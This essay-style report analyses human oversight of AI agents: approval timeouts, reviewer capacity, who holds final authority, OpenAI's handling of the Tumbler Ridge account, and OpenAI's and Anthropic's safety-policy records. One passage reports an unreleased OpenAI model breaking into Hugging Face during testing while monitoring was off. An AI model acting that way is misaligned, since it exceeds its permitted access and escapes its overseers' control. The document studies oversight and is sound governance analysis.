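| Proceed | The cycle starts | The patient gets treatment that a doctor would have stopped |

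Denying and waiting both hold back the treatment, but a denial closes the case, so the clinic knows it has to make another plan. Waiting leaves the case open and, in Sato's design, also blocks other changes in the same session. But if the oncologist is only an hour late, waiting lets the agent continue from where it stopped.

Passing the case to the next approver works well when one person is away, but it can't be the only default because the list of approvers eventually ends. After the last timeout, Sato allows only two outcomes. The standard setting suspends the case until someone restores it by hand, and the other ends the session.

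Proceeding without a reply would be forbidden in the chemotherapy case because Sato requires human approval for every medical action. The draft also forbids it for actions that the organisation has classed as high-value and for cases that went to a person because a policy required it. Where proceeding without a reply is allowed, the software must first check the action against policy. If the agent needs consent to use personal data, it must always treat silence as a refusal.

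These restrictions seem sensible, but the organisation still has to weigh the remaining risks for each type of action, because a single default would not suit them all. A hotel agent that holds a room for an hour without waiting for a decision does little harm, because the hotel can release the room. It is probably better for the agent to wait before charging the guest's card.

### How many cases people can review

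An organisation can estimate in advance how often its default will apply. Suppose its agents take 12,000 actions a day and escalate 1.5% of them. Each case takes 8 minutes to review, and three reviewers each have 6 productive hours a day.

> Cases: 12,000 × 1.5% = 180 a day
>
> Time needed: 180 × 8 minutes = 24 hours
>
> Capacity: 3 × 6 hours = 18 hours, or 135 cases a day

The backlog grows by 45 cases a day. After three days, 135 cases are waiting, so a new case waits a full working day. After twenty working days, 900 are waiting, and a new case waits almost seven working days. Any time limit of a few hours will expire long before a reviewer opens the case.

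If cases leave the queue when they time out, at least 45 of the 180 cases each day, or a quarter, get the default outcome. If the default is to proceed, those actions go ahead without a review that somebody thought they needed. If the default is to deny, the organisation turns them down without knowing whether they were any good. Passing cases on doesn't help if the next person on the list is one of the same three reviewers. Suspending cases may add work, because someone has to restore each session by hand.

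A fourth reviewer would raise capacity to 180 cases a day, which only matches the number escalated, so one reviewer's sick day would leave a backlog of 45. Five reviewers could handle 225 a day and clear such a backlog. The organisation could also escalate fewer cases by changing the confidence threshold or the policy. Three reviewers could keep up if the escalation rate fell from 1.5% to 1.125%.

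The other way to balance the numbers is to spend 6 minutes on each case instead of 8. This may happen without anyone choosing it, because reviewers with a long queue tend to hurry. In another of Sato's scenarios, a purchasing agent sends one approver 47 requests in 90 minutes, about one every two minutes. By the fortieth approval, her time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to less than three seconds. The software detects this, blocks further approvals and makes her take a half-hour break.

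To detect this, the software computes a *Human Readiness Score* between 0 and 1 from the approver's speed, the variety of her decisions, the share of recommended rationale records she completed, her session length and signs of emotional strain. The break starts only if the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each.

With the default weights, the score can miss the very behaviour in the scenario. Suppose the approver makes identical decisions in under three seconds each, so she scores 0 for speed and for variety. It is early in a long session, she shows no signs of strain, and nobody has recommended that she write any reasons. If the software gives her full marks for those three parts, her score is

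> (0.25 × 0) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.15 × 1) = 0.55

Her score is well above 0.40, so she can continue. An operator can raise the threshold to as much as 0.60, which would stop her, or recommend written reasons, which would lower her score to 0.35 if she skipped them. Either change is worth testing on real approvers, since a stricter threshold will also stop some people who are fast because the cases are easy.

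A forced break also lengthens the queue if requests keep coming at the same rate. At 8 minutes per case, the team completes almost four fewer reviews during a half-hour break, and the approver returns to even more pressure to rush.

It may work better to have reviewers approve whole plans instead of individual steps. If the 180 daily cases are steps in 60 plans, and each plan takes 15 minutes to review, the work falls from 24 hours to 15, which three reviewers can manage. But a plan that looks fine at the start can go wrong later, for example because a supplier's price changes. This is a good reason to keep Tallam's later checks for steps that depart from the approved plan or that nobody can reverse.

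A programmer who works with a coding agent faces a small version of the same problem. If the agent asks before it runs each command, and she answers a few dozen prompts an hour, she may start approving them without reading. If she turns off the prompts for a type of command, she has granted a waiver for commands she hasn't seen yet. The waiver is safer if it covers only one project and ends with the session. As with the referees' signatures in Nevada, her approval rate won't show whether she reads the prompts, so someone should check a sample of the commands she approved.

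### Who has the final say

So far, the organisation that uses the agent has also chosen the approvers. Wang (2026) asks in *Final Authority in AI Governance* whether final authority should instead lie with the provider, the company that built the model.

The provider's case is that it tests the model before anyone else and may discover a dangerous capability, or a tendency to fail on long tasks, that no customer could detect. It can then act before the problem spreads. It can also apply one rule to every customer, including those with careless managers or no trained reviewers. Wang cites as an example of this position a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which argues for blocking or reversing the release of models that fail safety standards.

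The case for the organisation is that it knows things the provider doesn't. Suppose an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The provider doesn't know whether the client has approved that firm or whether the receiving account is corporate or personal. If the agent needs to give a contractor temporary access during an emergency, only the organisation knows who may grant such an exception. The organisation also has to explain the action afterwards to its regulator and customers. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

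Wang would let the provider decide whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools, and let the organisation decide whether a particular action may go ahead. This division is reasonable, but it settles less than it seems to, because there may be little to disagree about on most actions. The provider's position, as Wang reports it, is about testing and release, and Amodei's argument doesn't require Anthropic to approve a customer's individual payments.

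Judging individual actions would also take a provider many reviewers. If it had 1,000 business customers and each sent it five cases a day, at 8 minutes per case it would need about 111 reviewers, each with 6 productive hours a day. The reviewers would still have to ask the customer for most of the relevant facts. A provider can set limits for types of action in advance much more easily than it can judge individual actions.

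Cases are harder when an action is risky both because of what the model can do and because of the local circumstances. For these, Wang recommends control by both sides, which leaves open what happens when they disagree. The cautious rule would let either side stop the action and require both to agree before it goes ahead. This rule is practical only for a small number of cases, because the organisation has to wait in two approval queues and can't proceed if either side fails to respond.

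Wang's comparison scores the two models on six criteria, and the organisation scores higher on five. Two of these, how well controls work across different software and how complete a record they leave, are also the main selling points of Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, the design Wang favours. Wang admits to being close to that design and to a risk of bias, so the tally shouldn't count for much.

Wang's claim that authority should go to whoever bears the consequences has a more serious problem. Wang mostly means legal and commercial consequences for the organisation, but when an agency wrongly denies benefits to somebody like Dana, she loses her apartment. The agency has more at stake than the model's provider, but that doesn't mean it will give enough weight to her interests. She would still need a right of appeal to someone outside the agency.

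Sato's rules divide authority to some extent. The organisation names its own approvers, but it can't remove medicine, aviation or nuclear work from the list of fields that need human approval. The draft doesn't settle what happens when an action passes from one organisation to another. The receiving organisation's software might not treat the action as needing review, and it has no agreed way to verify an approval the sender obtained. For now, a hospital that hands a task to a supplier's agent should get its own doctor's approval first and keep the proof.

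## OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to police

People with the authority to decide can receive an escalation and still make a decision that others consider a terrible mistake. In June 2025, OpenAI considered telling Canadian police about a user who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. It banned the account but didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). She then apparently shot herself.

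The case followed a familiar escalation process, although it concerned a user's account rather than an AI output awaiting approval. Software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the hardest question reportedly went to someone more senior.

### What happened in June 2025

OpenAI has given only a short account of its decision. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

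Most of what the public knows about the internal debate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on anonymous sources, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* notes. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior management to contact the police, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it.

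Survivors and victims' families have since sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral to police and that company leaders vetoed it. The plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

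| Step | OpenAI's statements | Anonymous sources and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An automated system detected the account | The user described gun violence over several days |
| Review | Human reviewers checked for rule violations and considered a referral | About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to call the police |
| Decision | The company banned the account and found that it didn't meet the threshold for a referral | Leaders rejected a recommendation to refer the case |
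| Decider | Not Lehane | Lehane |

It isn't clear how many people disagreed. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that the dozen employees themselves decided against a referral. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes a statement by the mother of a wounded girl, who says that 12 employees argued for one. If an executive overruled a whole review team, the executive's reasons need much closer examination than if the staff talked it over and settled on a ban, which would be an ordinary difference of opinion.

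### What "credible and imminent" meant

OpenAI said that an account's activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" to justify a referral, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The activity had to meet every part of this test. Someone who plans to attack his office next year may pose a credible risk, but not an imminent one. A threat to kill a referee tonight may not be credible if the person makes the same threat after every match.

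As OpenAI has described it, the test sets no probability or time period, so two careful people can read the same conversations and disagree. One may think a 2% chance of an attack within months is enough, while the other may want a specific date. The Next Web (2026) reports that employees saw signs of an imminent risk and that leaders applied a "higher threshold". This could mean that leaders used a stricter test than the employees. But Global News uses the same phrase to mean that a referral requires more than a ban does, so both groups may have applied the same test and reached different answers.

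If the press reports are right, the escalation worked. OpenAI's reviewers noticed a possible danger, passed the case to people who could act on it, and got a decision. At NASA, by contrast, Reinartz never took the engineers' concerns to the next level up. Training OpenAI's reviewers to escalate more reliably wouldn't have changed the result, because the dispute was apparently over how much risk justifies a call to the police. A case like this belongs under the "disputed standards" code, and somebody has to settle the referral policy as well as the case.

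OpenAI's stated test is whether there is a risk, but O'Leary writes that the company found no planning that met the threshold. A person can be dangerous without having described a plan to a chatbot, so if the reviewers were looking for a plan, they were applying a narrower test than the stated one.

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that it wasn't imminent, in the ordinary sense of the word, in June. But an imminence test works only if somebody keeps watching and can act when the danger gets closer. Once OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer see the user's conversations there and relied on a separate system to catch her if she came back.

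Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the shooter quickly moved to a second account after the ban. O'Leary confirms that OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The letter promises better detection but does not explain why the existing system missed her.

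### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the shooting. On 20 February, it publicly confirmed that it had earlier banned the account. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February.

The letter keeps the words "imminent and credible" but makes the criteria more flexible, so a case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. By September it was in touch with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, according to a statement from Solomon's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

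O'Leary writes that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The attack was still eight months away in June, so "imminent" must now cover much more than it did. But the public still doesn't know what the new threshold is, only that this account would meet it.

It is also unclear which part of the old test the account failed. Narcity cites a Mother Jones claim that OpenAI banned the account for discussing an attack on a well-known, real shopping mall. If that's accurate, the user had named a target, so the missing part must have been something else, such as timing or a belief that she meant it.

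In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to DW. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". Altman's apology and O'Leary's letter leave open whether the staff correctly applied an old test that was too narrow or got the decision wrong.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the current process. Trained staff assess flagged accounts, and the more serious cases go to an in-depth investigation that uses structured risk criteria. Users can appeal a ban, but the post mentions no similar appeal for a reviewer whose recommendation to call the police is rejected. That reviewer may be the only person in a position to object, because any future victims don't know that the case exists.

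### The argument over the threshold

Lowering the threshold for referral would catch more of the dangerous users, but it would also send police the private conversations of many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of their users will later attack someone.

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 50 | 1,000 |
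| Future attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| Other people among them | 48 | 996 |

The looser test finds two more attackers, but it also means referring 948 more people who would never have hurt anyone. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the looser test prevents one more attack. For the families in Tumbler Ridge, preventing that attack would be reason enough to use it. But the comparison also depends on what happens to the other 948 people.

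OpenAI's February statement gave two reasons for caution, which were privacy and the distress that unannounced police visits to people's homes can cause. In Global News, the company mentions young people and their families in particular. Police visits can also be fatal. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Coroners inquest into fatal police shooting in Opitsaht* (2026) reports that Chantel Moore, a member of the Tla-o-qui-aht First Nation, died during a late-night police wellness check in New Brunswick in 2020. Her death did not involve a chatbot, but more referrals would probably mean more such visits. Fear of a visit may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts, including people whom a chatbot could have directed to a helpline.

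British Columbia, which has also sued OpenAI, rejects the argument that privacy rules stood in the way of a referral. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's point that the company already had the user's name, email address and approximate location. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This answers the privacy argument, but doesn't establish how often a company should use that permission.

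The two sides also disagree about what a referral would have achieved. The province claims in its complaint that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The shooter had a history of mental health contacts with police, Hindustan Times reports in *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. Officers might have combined the conversations with what they already knew and acted, or made one more visit that changed nothing. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped her, and thinks that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

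Police who receive a referral could check their own records or phone a relative before visiting the person, though. A gentler response makes a false alarm less harmful, which under Chow's rule justifies referring cases at a lower probability of harm. The direct contact with the RCMP may therefore matter as much as the new criteria, if it lets OpenAI and the police agree on how police handle doubtful cases.

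### Who has been able to check the decision

The police have seen more than anyone else outside OpenAI. An RCMP spokesman said in September that every company asked for information had complied. But the police investigation is mainly about the crime. Mother Jones reports that in October the FBI arrested a woman in Washington State who allegedly gave the shooter advice and money in the six months before the attack. She has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, part of the preparation began after OpenAI had closed the June case.

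Other public bodies have had less success getting information from OpenAI. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. The commissioner opened an investigation in June, after the company failed to comply, and later ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The provincial government says OpenAI also refused to show it the conversations. OpenAI may have legal grounds for both refusals, but for now neither body can compare the decision with the evidence behind it.

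The lawsuits may force some of these records into court. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims by survivors and families, and the province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The provincial government then lost an election, and in November the departing attorney general called on the incoming premier to continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). A coroner's inquest is also due, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices in September.

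Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for cases involving violence. It had not passed second reading by the autumn, when Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate discussion* appeared. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes an AI safety advocate as saying that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. One such detail is whether anyone outside a company will be able to examine its threshold for calling the police and its decisions on cases that fall just short of that threshold.

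### What the file should contain

OpenAI may well have kept a thorough record of its decision. It wouldn't need to publish that record for an outsider to judge the decision, because a regulator could read it in confidence. But the record would have to date from the time of the decision, because anyone recalling June 2025 now also knows what happened in February 2026.

The record should start with a fixed copy of the conversations the reviewers read and a note of anything they chose not to look up. Without these, an investigator who has read both accounts may blame the reviewers for missing something the user wrote months later. The company could also claim that the reviewers knew less than they did.

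The file should then give the version of the test in force and a finding on each part of it. "Credible: yes. Serious harm to others: yes. Imminent: no" would take a few seconds to write, and an outsider would learn far more from it than from "did not meet the threshold". The date of the version matters too. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI didn't answer when asked exactly when it had changed its criteria.

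Reviewers should record their recommendations before the senior person decides, so that nobody adjusts a view to match the result. The senior person should then answer the main objection in writing. For example, a reviewer might write, "I would refer this, because the user has returned to the same plan on four days." The senior person might reply that the plan comes from a novel the user is writing, and cite the messages that show it. A reply of only "not imminent" would leave the disagreement unresolved, but an outsider could still see from the record what it was about.

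Lawyers can demand written dissent in a lawsuit, which gives a company a reason to keep arguments out of writing. But this offers limited protection, since the dissent at OpenAI apparently reached a newspaper. Recording dissent may also lead reviewers to recommend a referral every time to protect themselves. The company can check for this by comparing how often each reviewer recommends a referral and how those cases turn out.

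The file should also include the name of the person who made the decision, even if the public learns only their role. Kwon's denial rules out one executive but doesn't identify who decided. A regulator could use the name to check for conflicts of interest. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI put its reputation first, and Kwon says it is "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. A rule barring anyone responsible for the company's image from deciding referrals would make that dispute easier to settle.

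### When to reopen a closed case

The file also needs a list of events that reopen the case, such as a banned user returning under a new account or a warning from the police or another platform. When a risk seems credible but not yet imminent, the company could set a date to review the case again.

A change in the referral criteria should also reopen old cases. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had started working with experts on its criteria "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over the past several months, so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If they included the more flexible criteria, the June account already qualified for a referral by then, and a rule to recheck old cases could have sent it to the police in time. This is speculative without the date of the change.

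Altman has since agreed to Solomon's request to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon's office said in September that the company had undertaken a review of past cases. The number of cases it reopened and then referred to police would help show how much the new test differs from the old one.

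Recorded dissent would show where to start such a review. For example, a company with 2,000 closed cases would need 1,000 hours to recheck them all at half an hour each. If reviewers had disagreed with the outcome in 60 of them, the company could recheck those in 30 hours before working through the rest.

Reopening a case also requires the company to keep the conversations of people it has banned, most of whom will never hurt anyone. A deletion date would limit this intrusion, but it would have to allow for gaps as long as the eight months between the ban and the shooting. If the company had deleted the file after six months, reviewers could not have reread the conversations in January.

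## How OpenAI and Anthropic record departures from their safety policies

OpenAI has published more about how it decides whether to release a powerful model than about how it decides whether to call the police. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development.

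### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews two documents before a release. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report covers how someone could cause severe harm with the model, how well the planned safeguards would prevent that, and how much risk would remain.

The SAG can then recommend releasing the model, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. For example, it might recommend that only laboratories OpenAI has vetted get access to a model that is good at biology.

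These are only recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects them and makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

If the SAG finds a model's safeguards insufficient and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the release is on paper an ordinary approval, because he is the assigned decision-maker. A register that lists only exceptions would therefore omit it, even though it would look like a serious exception to most people. The record of every release should include what the SAG recommended and whether leadership followed the advice.

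The framework also leaves unclear whether such a release would break OpenAI's rules. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. But Appendix B, which sets out the decision-making rules, lets leadership accept "any residual risks". The text would partly support a chief executive who said he had disagreed with the SAG about what was sufficient, but also an employee who said the chief executive had released a model without the required safeguards.

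Appendix B also lets leadership decide without the SAG taking part, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". If leadership had to wait for advice, the SAG could block any release by asking for more tests. But the rule has no conditions, so leadership doesn't have to show that the matter is urgent, that the SAG has missed a deadline, or that waiting would cause harm.

This leaves a gap in the records. OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning. If leadership leaves the SAG out, there may be no SAG decision to document, so OpenAI could have the fewest records of its most unusual cases. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the list of what it will publish doesn't include the SAG's recommendation or whether the SAG took part.

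Employees can see a bit more, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who finds that the SAG advised against a release can compare that advice with what the company did and report a possible violation. OpenAI says it will track and investigate such reports and take corrective action if they prove correct. The framework sets no deadline for an investigation and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the result.

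The SAG is not very independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If four members think the safeguards are insufficient and the chair disagrees, the chair's view can become the SAG's recommendation. As with the police referrals, the file should show what each member thought before the final decision.

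### What happened to the emergency fast track

The first version of the framework included a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops rapidly (OpenAI, 2023). The Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair was to coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The 2025 version keeps this procedure almost word for word, but replaces the Preparedness team with an unspecified "we".

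| | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request the fast track | The Preparedness team | "We" |
| Practice for emergencies | Safety drills, recommended at least once a year | No drills, but continuous attempts to break the safeguards |
| Regular reports to the board | Monthly by default | None specified |
| Other information for the board | Documentation without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and reports on demand |
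| Appointment of SAG members | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of risk evaluations | Independent tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and they are feasible |

The fast track is an urgent escalation that gives the person who raises the alarm a quicker hearing but no power to stop anything. Leadership already has that power and can also approve a release without the SAG, so it doesn't need the fast track. Employees need it when they have found a danger and can't act on it themselves.

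OpenAI's procedure for urgent cases leaves out basic details. It doesn't define "urgently" or specify what happens if the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) doesn't answer. If an employee discovered on a Friday evening that a safeguard had stopped working, and the chair was on a plane, a deputy and a two-hour deadline would help more than a general promise to act quickly. A yearly drill might have exposed these gaps before a real emergency.

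The missing team name also matters more now that the Preparedness team's status is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, an employee who has to find out during an emergency which team handles the fast track will lose time.

### What the 2026 documents add

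In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says the new document applies it to specific regulations. The new document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It has no fast track of its own and refers readers to Appendix B for details about who decides.

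OpenAI's rules on written reasons are better, though. The company has to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's risks because a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with weapons. If users find a way around the filter, that reason no longer holds, and the company should reconsider its decision. Naming such conditions can work better than setting an expiry date, because a safeguard may fail long before that date.

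OpenAI also has to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It must publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the remediation plan, so outsiders can learn that OpenAI changed a rule but may not learn that it broke one.

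By August, the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it was now doing so when Astra might already have reached it.

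A company can avoid recording an exception by changing a rule just before its work on a model would break it, though rewriting a rule that has stopped working is legitimate. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. To check whether OpenAI followed this rule, an outsider would need to know when it made its finding about Astra, which version of the framework applied that day, and what work continued afterwards.

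The other event behind the rewrite occurred during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. On this account, nobody weighed the risk and granted a waiver, so even a register of every granted exception would not have included the missing monitoring.

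OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A firm requirement makes gaps easier to find because an auditor can compare the list of training runs with the list of monitored runs.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The goal is a *safety case* like those in aviation and nuclear power, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match those industries' rigor, and in September it was still working on a framework for safety cases.

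By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI blog post, says the company "may" review its determinations with the SAG. The 2025 framework requires the SAG to assess every release it covers. The post doesn't repeal that rule, and its looser wording may just reflect the larger number of reviews. But if the SAG now reviews only some cases, OpenAI should record how it chooses them.

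### Lower safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that this change could let it release one posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. AI safety experts disagreed about the policy update as a whole, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

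The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms what the rival has done. OpenAI must also find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It also has to share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards may achieve little once the same help is available elsewhere. If anyone can get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience honest researchers. A cautious company would also lose customers to a careless one without making the world safer.

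However, the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50. OpenAI could cut its rate to 60 and still meet the requirement, although 40 dangerous requests would get through instead of one. Whether the clause prevents this depends almost entirely on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase in overall risk.

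That judgment is hard to make well. The people who would misuse OpenAI's model aren't necessarily those who use the rival's, and OpenAI's model may be easier to use or better at the task. Having two poorly protected models on the market would also make it easier for a third company to argue that one more hardly matters.

An adjustment under this clause is broader than a waiver, because it changes what OpenAI requires in a whole capability area instead of exempting one named system. It also has no expiry date. If the rival withdraws its model, the reason for the lower safeguards disappears, but OpenAI has no stated duty to restore them.

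OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats the promise of public acknowledgement but doesn't specify what the notice must contain or whether it must come before the change takes effect. One sentence saying that OpenAI had adjusted its biological safeguards might satisfy this promise. A more useful notice would name the rival's model, the safeguard OpenAI had weakened, the evidence on overall risk, and a date for reviewing the change.

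OpenAI might not need the clause. When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the SAG to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, which doesn't require a public acknowledgement. To prevent this, OpenAI could have the SAG state whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the rival's release. If not, the company should have to make the public acknowledgement.

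### The dispute over approvals for GPT-4

Before OpenAI created the SAG, it and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 where OpenAI's directors discussed three controversial additions to GPT-4. By Hagey's account, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

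It matters a lot why the other two approvals were missing. The safety board might have rejected the additions, or nobody might have submitted them. Someone might have thought the additions didn't need approval, or that an earlier approval of the model covered them. Altman might have misled the directors, or repeated something a colleague had told him. You can't tell from a list of approvals which explanation is right, because the two approvals would be missing from it in every case.

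A list of submissions could have ruled some of them out. For each addition, it would show the date of the request, the exact feature and model version, and whether the board had approved it, refused it or not yet decided. If somebody had decided that a feature didn't need review, the list would give their name and reason. The directors would still have had to ask Altman what he knew at the time, but they wouldn't have had to argue about what the safety board had done.

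In the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had used an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

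It should have been easy to tell from Microsoft's own logs which model a search engine had used. Comparing those logs with the safety board's list of approvals would also have exposed the missing review.

### How Anthropic handles reports of noncompliance

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to the dangers the model could pose. In February 2026, the company adopted a separate noncompliance policy, which covers what happens when somebody thinks Anthropic has broken its own rules.

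The noncompliance policy lets employees raise questions informally without making a formal report. Suppose an employee notices that a safety test used last week's version of a model. She asks the person in charge, who shows her that the team has already repeated the test on the current version. Treating her question as an accusation would waste everyone's time and might stop her from asking again.

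But informal questions can also point to a problem that nobody notices. If ten employees separately ask about the same missing test and each accepts a reassuring answer, there are still no formal reports. Anthropic could count informal questions anonymously by topic and look more closely when several people ask about the same thing. Employees should also know whether they have made a formal report, since they may otherwise wait for an investigation that nobody has started.

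The policy provides for investigations of formal reports and for quarterly updates to Anthropic's board. Regular updates are better than the approach in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which mostly depends on directors knowing what to ask for. But a quarterly check is too slow for serious cases, as it is with Nevada's governance committee. The board should hear about a serious breach before the affected model is released.

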